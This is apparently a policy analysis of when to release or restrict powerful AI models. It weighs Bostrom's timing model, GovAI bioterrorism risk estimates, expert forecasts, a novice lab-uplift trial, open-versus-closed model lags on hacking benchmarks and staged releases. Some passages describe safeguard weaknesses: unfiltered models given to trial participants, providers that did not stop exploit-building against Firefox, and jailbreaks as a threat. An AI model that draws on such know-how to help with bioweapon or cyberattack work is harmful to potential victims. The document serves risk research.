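*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises Jones's result that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. If an AI adds one percentage point a year to the risk of extinction but lowers everyone's risk of dying from other causes by the same amount, each person is as likely to survive the year as before. Humanity's survival becomes much less certain, and the main dispute over Bostrom's own model is whether that matters separately from each person's chance of survival.

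### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

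(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. As with the 12 percent limit in the earlier example, it is a poor guide to timing. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk at launch falls by a constant fraction each year while people continue to die of other causes. With no difference in quality of life, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

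(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With no discounting, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19 percent.

Here too, the discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. The table uses the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, with waits calculated from Bostrom's formulas.

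| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If AI would lengthen life but not improve it, most of the gain is centuries away. Discounting shrinks that gain compared with the next few decades of ordinary life, which makes waiting more attractive. If AI would also make life much better straight away, someone who discounts the future heavily wants that improvement soon.

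Bostrom also accounts for most people valuing the first extra decades of life more than later ones. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a case with this adjustment, a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch and a starting risk of 50 percent. The optimal wait in that case is 1.6 years if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, 8.4 years if it falls by 10 percent and 4.4 years if it falls by 1 percent. The longest waits, of over 100 years, require a starting risk of 80 percent or more and almost no safety progress.

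The best date differs from person to person. With the 50 percent starting risk and no discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward, since people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

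### A short pause late in development

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years.

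Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, then falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve and 10 percent a year after that. These rates are invented. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the formulas give a best pause of 15 months, which lowers the risk to 5.6 percent. If the risk fell by only 10 percent a year throughout, the best pause would be zero. The pause is worthwhile in this example only because of the early burst of fast progress, and nobody has measured how large such a burst would be. The basic hazard model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has no such burst, yet it supports a pause at the start of the period.

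Bostrom gives another reason to keep the pause short. Systems close to superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, so the background danger could rise during the pause. If anti-aging treatments arrived before superintelligence, fewer people would die during the pause, and the best pause would be longer.

He also models tests that a dangerous system often fails and a safe one usually passes. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

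A real pause could go wrong in ways the models leave out. Bostrom worries that one might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret or military programmes, let unused chips pile up, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He estimates current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses in his tables.

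### People who do not exist yet

All of Bostrom's results count only the interests of people who are alive now. He leaves the perspective that also counts future generations to later work. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took that perspective and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, summarises the 2003 reasoning: faster progress might save billions of lives, but extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. The essay rejects this as a reason to go slowly.

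In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's 2026 paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for the choice to count only existing people, even if Bostrom presents it only as one perspective. Häggström also argues that the calculation replaces people's actual preferences with their expected wellbeing. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject that Bostrom's paper does not mention.

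Readers made similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the perspective as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. On preferences, he argues in the paper that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out. This argument does not cover anyone who cares about people not yet born, as Häggström says he does.

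Adding a term to Bostrom's formula for the value people place on humanity's survival shows how much the result depends on that value. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life. The starting risk is again 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Best wait | Risk at launch |
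|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | 19% |
| 1,400 years of life | 17 years | 8% |
| 14,000 years of life | 39 years | 0.8% |

Even somebody who cared only about humanity's survival would not wait forever, because something other than AI could destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that balances this danger against the danger from AI. In the same example, the best wait would be about 38 years if other causes had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and about 17 years if the chance were 1 percent.

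These differences matter less for most of the capabilities that restrictions cover. Nearly all the victims of an attack on hospitals or banks would be people already alive, as would most of the users who lose by waiting. The weight given to future people is decisive only if the capability could plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse, as some people fear engineered pathogens could.

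## Expert estimates of the harm a month of delay prevents

Weighing a delay against its forgone benefits requires an estimate of the harm each month of delay prevents. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an engineered pathogen, so researchers cannot base an estimate for these pathogens on past attacks. They have instead combined scattered data with expert judgement. The most detailed attempt is GovAI's model of bioterrorism, which Luca Righetti published in 2025.

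The model covers attacks in which one person or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out attacks by states or larger terrorist groups, and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### Six factors

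The model multiplies six quantities:

yearly expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D.

- A is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the share of the remaining people who would try in a given year.
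- E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20 percent.
- D is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

A and D have the firmest support because good data exist on education and on the size of natural epidemics. Experts disagree widely about L, R and E.

Righetti estimated the first four factors separately for three groups. One group is the about 150,000 people who have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money. He assumed that 20 percent of them could make a virus, that two thirds of those could also overcome the practical obstacles, and that 0.3 in a million of the people who could do both would try each year. That gives a 0.6 percent yearly chance of an attack by someone in this group and a 0.12 percent yearly chance of an epidemic.

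He then supposed that an AI system passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 percent. It also helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. The table multiplies Righetti's rounded inputs for each group.

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic without the AI | With the AI |
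|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

In Righetti's own simulations, which let every input vary, the probability rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values each life at $8.75 million, a US government figure, so the extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year. GovAI's web page for the report gives a smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and about 10,000 deaths.

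The 10-point rise among science graduates accounts for only about a third of the increase in the table. Righetti also assumed that the AI would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates, raise that of people without science degrees tenfold, and lead twice as many people without doctorates to attempt an attack because it looked easier. Without the assumed rise in attempts, which no laboratory trial can test, the total would be 0.69 percent and almost half of the increase would disappear.

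### From a year to a month

Dividing the yearly increase by 12 gives about 1,000 expected deaths, or a little over $8 billion, for each month of delay. This conversion is valid if the risk is per-actor, defences improve by a fixed calendar date and the restriction delays everyone, because each month of delay then removes one month of exposure, as in the earlier calculation with actor-years.

The next table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. The cases are invented, but all start from Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths.

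| What goes wrong | Expected deaths prevented by a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Four in five would-be attackers have a substitute | 200 |
| Defences are always complete three years after release | 140 |
| The first capable actor creates all of the risk | 340, or none if that actor is exempt |

The estimated harm that a month of delay prevents falls in proportion to the number of attackers who have a substitute for the delayed model. When a single company withholds its model, substitutes are the most likely reason for the delay to prevent less harm than estimated.

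If defences are always finished three years after release, delaying release by a month also delays them by a month, so the 140 deaths come entirely from discounting at 5 percent a year.

First-arrival risk in the table is an assumed one-off expected loss of 12,000 deaths. This loss is assumed to halve every two years as people prepare, so a month of preparation lowers it by about 3 percent.

Failures can also occur together. If four in five attackers have a substitute and defences are always ready three years after release, a month's delay prevents about 28 deaths, less than a thirtieth of the original figure.

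Some exemptions barely reduce the benefit of a delay. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without the AI but only an eighth of the increase it causes. In this model, a developer that gave all of them access and delayed it for everyone else would still prevent about 880 deaths a month. That supports vetted access for researchers, provided that they don't share the model.

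The estimate of 1,000 deaths could also be too low, even if every condition holds. Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of his simulated results, and his 90 percent range for the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The average matters more than the median for a decision about delay, because it accounts fully for the small chance of an enormous death toll. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities that vary by factors of ten or more, the average increase is about 50,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 a month.

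The figure also depends on which capability is delayed. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, and expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Delaying that combination of abilities by a month would prevent about 4,200 deaths, calculated from the midpoints as before.

### Reviewers and a rival estimate

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) read a draft of Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 with the AI, or 500 more deaths a month. The specialists' medians rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000, or about 170 more a month. All of them had seen Righetti's numbers first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his.

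In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rougher estimate for a different decision, whether to publish the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publication would cause around 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping all such models closed with good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is $100 billion to $1 trillion of damage a year. Under the same three conditions, delaying publication by a month would prevent about 8,000 deaths, or $8 billion to $80 billion of damage.

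His reasoning is much less detailed than Righetti's. He thought open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he said killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so most of the 100,000 must come from the rise being larger than that and from the possibility of something worse than Covid-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain and said it depended heavily on how many slightly competent people would try.

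The overlap between the two dollar figures is weak evidence that either is right. Greenblatt expected about eight times as many extra deaths as Righetti, and the figures overlap only because he allowed for a much lower value per life. He also thought that open models at this level of capability would probably do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers work on the risk of losing control of AI. In his view, then, the benefits lost to a delay could outweigh the deaths it prevents.

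### A survey of biologists and forecasters

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of capability.

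| Situation | Median expert's yearly chance |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Raising the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 100 a month, because the survey counted only epidemics that kill 100,000 people or more. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the increase would be 2,500 deaths a month. The value of a month's delay therefore depends as much on an epidemic's severity as on its likelihood, and the survey's headline figures cover only likelihood.

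The last two rows matter more for policy. The safeguards and screening remove almost nine tenths of the increase that experts attributed to AI. They include protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), a ban on publishing the weights of the most advanced models, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. If these measures were already in place, a month's delay would prevent about a tenth as much harm. If a government needed six months to introduce them, a six-month delay would protect people during the most dangerous period, and further delay would add much less protection.

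The experts were wrong about how soon AI would reach these levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, reports that most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. A regulator that timed a restriction by those forecasts would have started it years too late.

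### What happened in the laboratory

The same model was available to participants in a trial that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The organisers supplied a laboratory and materials but no instructions.

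The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people (5.2 percent) succeeded in the AI group and five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The AI group did better on some other measures. Its members succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant when the analysis included everyone. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight disadvantage.

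So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results are barely compatible with the rise of 10 percentage points that Righetti assumed. But his test requires people to buy their own materials and complete the whole process, which is harder than the separate tasks in the trial.

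With the pooled estimate in Righetti's model, AI makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If it changes nothing else, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 2,800 a year. A month's delay then prevents about 70 deaths instead of 1,000, or about 270 at the top of the estimate's range. These figures apply to mid-2025 models used by novices, and both models and users have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

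The trial also casts doubt on one of the survey's conditional forecasts. Experts thought risk would rise fivefold if an AI could match top virologists on the troubleshooting test. But o3 had passed that test, and access to it and similar models did not clearly improve what novices could complete. The people who wrote and answered the test questions already knew what to look for, whereas a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

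### Forecasters who saw the results

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was a 12 percent success rate with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, forecasting 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, but they also expected AI to help far more than it did.

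The surprise changed their views on epidemics only a little. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and nearly half didn't change their number. This is reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from skilled people or laboratory accidents, since a trial of novices provides little information about either.

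Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that, in a future trial, 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it. The median forecast of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. In Righetti's model, a 10-point gain in laboratory success, combined with help in planning, raises the risk sevenfold. His starting figure covers only lone attackers, whereas the forecasters' also includes accidents, so the same absolute increase is a smaller multiple of theirs. But the forecasters' absolute increase was also smaller, at 0.4 percentage points compared with Righetti's 0.9. On their estimates, a month's delay would prevent less than half as much harm, assuming equally severe epidemics.

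### How many people would try?

Individual forecasts differ much more than the medians do. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. If two people held the forecasts at either end of that range and agreed on everything else, including the proportion by which AI raises the risk, one would value a month's delay 200 times as highly as the other.

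Much of the uncertainty in GovAI's model comes from R, the share of capable people who would try in a given year. Righetti looked for comparable events. Past attempts to get biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while recorded plots to assassinate American presidents suggested 0.1 per million people. Some experts he surveyed gave rates as high as 100 per million. He thought some high answers came from experts misreading the question, and he gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons.

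The public record may also be incomplete. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. That would be at least 30 times the rate of known incidents. If attempts to make a virus were equally under-reported, the 1,000 deaths a month would become 30,000. But if almost nobody who could make a virus wanted to, a month's delay would prevent very few deaths.

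Waiting for more data would do little to show whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent or 1 percent. Twenty years without an epidemic would be likely in either case, with a 97 percent chance at the lower rate and an 82 percent chance at the higher one.

Expert estimates are more informative about proportions than about absolute amounts of harm. If safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, they do so whether ten people or a thousand would try to cause harm. The proportional effect of substitutes on the value of delay doesn't depend on that number either. But judging whether a delay is worth its forgone benefits requires an estimate of the absolute number of deaths it would prevent.

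### Cyberattacks

Estimates for hacking can use the same kind of multiplication. Suppose 500 criminal groups each attempt four serious intrusions a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. Because attacks are common, an analyst can compare this figure with the losses victims report, which isn't possible for the baseline in a model of engineered epidemics.

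If an AI model doubles the success rate, losses rise by $200 million a year, and a month's delay is worth about $17 million under the same three conditions. If the model also lets each group make ten times as many attempts, the delay is worth about $320 million. These inputs are invented, but they show why an estimate based only on how well a model hacks could be badly wrong, since AI may do most of its damage by increasing the number of attempts.

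Estimating how a new model will affect attackers still relies on judgement, even when past losses are known. *The Oracle's Gambit*, for instance, used one language model's estimates of success rates. Incident records could correct such estimates within months of a model's release, if investigators can tell which attacks involved AI.

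## Measured lags between frontier and open models

The time others need to match a new hacking model is easier to measure than the harm the model causes. Researchers give closed and open-weight models the same tests and compare the release dates of models with similar scores. Most lags they found in 2026 are between three and seven months.

### Matching scores on an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and found the last date on which the best model available was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI's previous comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average lag of three months.

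The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model had to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Kimi K2.6 had therefore not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by central estimate, but it may have under Epoch's 5 percent rule, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely.

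An average also doesn't show how much the lag varies. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every three months somebody publishes an open model that matches the closed frontier of two months earlier. The lag is two months on the day of each open release, grows to five months just before the next, and averages three and a half. A capability slightly beyond the latest open model therefore becomes open five months after closed models reach it, while one that the next open model only just reaches becomes open after two.

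Lags measured on the day an open model is released are near the low point of this cycle. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Open models have taken much longer to catch up on some capabilities. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

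Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The index also leaves out unreleased models, some of which may be better than any released model.

### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

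The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall result was level with that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model of its time, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

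AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

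The open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that Opus 4.5, an older closed model, and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices. An attacker with $1,000 could run 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4-Pro. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Lags between release dates don't measure this difference, although cheaper attempts could greatly increase the number of attacks.

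### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. On at least one benchmark, an open model matched it within months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the benchmark has only 41 tasks.

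Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos have arrived. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and restricted Mythos. On a broader set of hacking tests, GLM-5.3 was behind by the six to seven months that Barry reported.

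Even within browser hacking, the result depends on the target. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tried, at about $1,000 each. Similar attempts against Chrome failed after they spent around $100,000. GLM-5.3 was therefore an adequate substitute for a restricted model for attacking Firefox this way, but the experiments had not shown the same for Chrome. They expected the gap to change again soon, since the weights of a possibly stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were due in early November.

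### Running a capability at home

The leading open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If the first open model with a given general ability arrives after four months, that ability reaches gaming computers up to eight months later. Nobody appears to have measured this lag for hacking, and long attacks may require more from a model than the tests behind the finding.

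The additional wait matters only to people who avoid both hosted models and rented computers, which may be a small group. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, none of which refused or stopped the work.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ widely: about threefold, about sixfold, and between 16-fold and 60-fold. The table shows how long, at each rate, a developer with less computing power would have to wait before it could train a model to the same level.

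| Yearly gain | Half the computation | A tenth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 3.0 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A policy that halves a rival's computing power therefore gains almost eight months at the lowest rate and only two at the highest.

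Part of the disagreement may come from which models people compare. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computation 21 months later, an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year. But an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computation after only three months. That would be a gain of roughly 4,000 times a year, a pace that obviously doesn't continue. Developers differ in how efficiently they train at any given time, and a comparison over a few months turns that one-off difference into an enormous yearly rate. The computation figures for closed models are also outsiders' estimates.

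The slower rates of efficiency gain are hard to reconcile with the measured lags. Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of its estimated computation. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer with that much less computation would need more than two years to match GPT-5. Even a 60-fold yearly gain would take seven months. GPT-5's developers may have used far more computation than its score required, and Kimi K2.5's developers may also have had help.

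### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is one thing that may help open models catch up with frontier models. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models made through unauthorised distillation do not fully match the original's performance, though they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that distilled models no longer always fall short, and gave the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

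Neither side estimated how many months distillation saves, a necessary input to a model of delay. Measuring this would require comparing the same developer's progress with and without a rival's answers. Gan's estimate of how much a follower learns from the leader rests on assumed lags, so it can't be used to measure the time saved. The weaker results of open models on private tests are consistent with the White House's claim, but tuning a model to public tests would produce the same pattern without any copying.

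Restricting one model may also leave imitators with comparable models to copy. Few people could query Mythos after April, but OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI had found a similarly large jump in both. Whether Z.ai trained on either model's answers is unknown, but Anthropic's restriction alone would not have kept it from getting examples of advanced hacking.

### How much of the lag does a restriction cause?

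Open models lag behind closed ones even when access to the closed models is unrestricted. GLM-5.2 took four months to match Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, although anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on ExploitBench after a similar time, although access to Mythos was restricted. If the restriction had slowed Mythos's imitators a lot, the second lag would probably have been longer. Comparing two lags measured on different tests gives very weak evidence, but so far there is no sign that the restriction made people wait longer for a downloadable model.

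The restriction made criminals who would have bought access to Mythos wait until August. A spy agency that steals the weights might not wait at all, and no public test can measure how long theft takes. Someone who will only use a home computer might wait a year, mostly for reasons unrelated to the restriction.

Attackers also need time to prepare after they gain access to a model. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on preparation and early experiments before their Firefox attacks cost $1,000 each. The first criminal group might need weeks for that work, but a later group could copy the set-up. Defenders may take even longer to adapt. Papadatos, interviewed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

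Measuring from the release date also starts the count too late for first-arrival risk, because the developer has the capability as soon as its model works. That can be months before anyone outside can use the model, and none of these lags includes that period.

### Lags as substitution rates

The lags can replace one assumed input in Commey's formula for a defender-first window if they represent the average time sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute. Dividing 12 by the lag in months gives the yearly rate, which is 3.0 for a four-month lag and 1.7 for a seven-month lag. The table gives the chance that selected defenders finish in time during a one-year window, using Commey's assumed deployment rate of 2.5 a year. The last column assumes that the substitute always arrives exactly when the lag ends.

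| Lag | Yearly rate | Chance at a constant rate | Chance with a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (assumed) | 0.95 | 70% | 92% |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 58% | 77% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 55% | 71% |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 45% | 57% |

With the measured lags, the chance drops from about 70 percent to between 45 and 58 percent. But a constant rate suits theft better than open-weight releases. With a four-month lag, it implies a 22 percent chance that a substitute appears in the first month. If releases instead follow the fixed dates and theft is added at a constant rate of 0.25 a year, the chance is 73 percent for a seven-month lag and 55 percent for a four-month lag.

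The chance that defenders deploy protections before open models catch up depends more on how fast they work than on which of these lags is right. Assuming a constant deployment rate, that chance would be between 14 and 20 percent if defenders needed two years on average instead of just under five months. Researchers have measured the lags several times, but Commey's deployment rate is an assumption.

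The conversion also raises only the adversaries' rate, although defenders can download an open model the same day. If both groups got their substitutes only from open releases, adversaries would lose the access advantage that Commey's baseline gives them.

Groups waiting for the same open model all become capable on the day it is released, along with everyone else who can rent a server, so the number of capable actors jumps. Adding up the rates of several attackers, as one would for independent thieves, is therefore wrong here as well, because ten groups waiting for a release do not make it arrive ten times sooner.

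That jump can matter more for per-actor risk than the customers a restriction turns away. Suppose an open equivalent arrives after five months, 1,000 groups would use it, and defences will be complete after eight months. If 100 of those groups would have bought access on the first day, keeping them out until the open release removes about 42 actor-years of access. Slowing the imitators enough to delay that release by one month removes about 83 actor-years.

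## What staged and restricted releases have shown

The models mostly assume how fast defenders work during a head start. Developers have occasionally held back a model, or one of its abilities, and reported what people did in the meantime, which provides some evidence of the actual speed.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Commey calls the staged release of GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

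OpenAI and four outside research groups used the delay to study misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the full model's texts 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

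In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full GPT-2 model. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. The replica appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement, so the last eleven weeks of the staged release delayed hardly anyone who wanted a model of that size. People who could accept slightly less convincing text had waited only until May.

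By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the precautions worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The months of delay also produced more knowledge than protection, because nobody can fix readers' gullibility the way they can patch a software flaw.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Software flaws can be repaired, so Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is a better test of a defender-first window. Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. About 50 organisations took part at first, and according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*, Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to them and to open-source maintainers.

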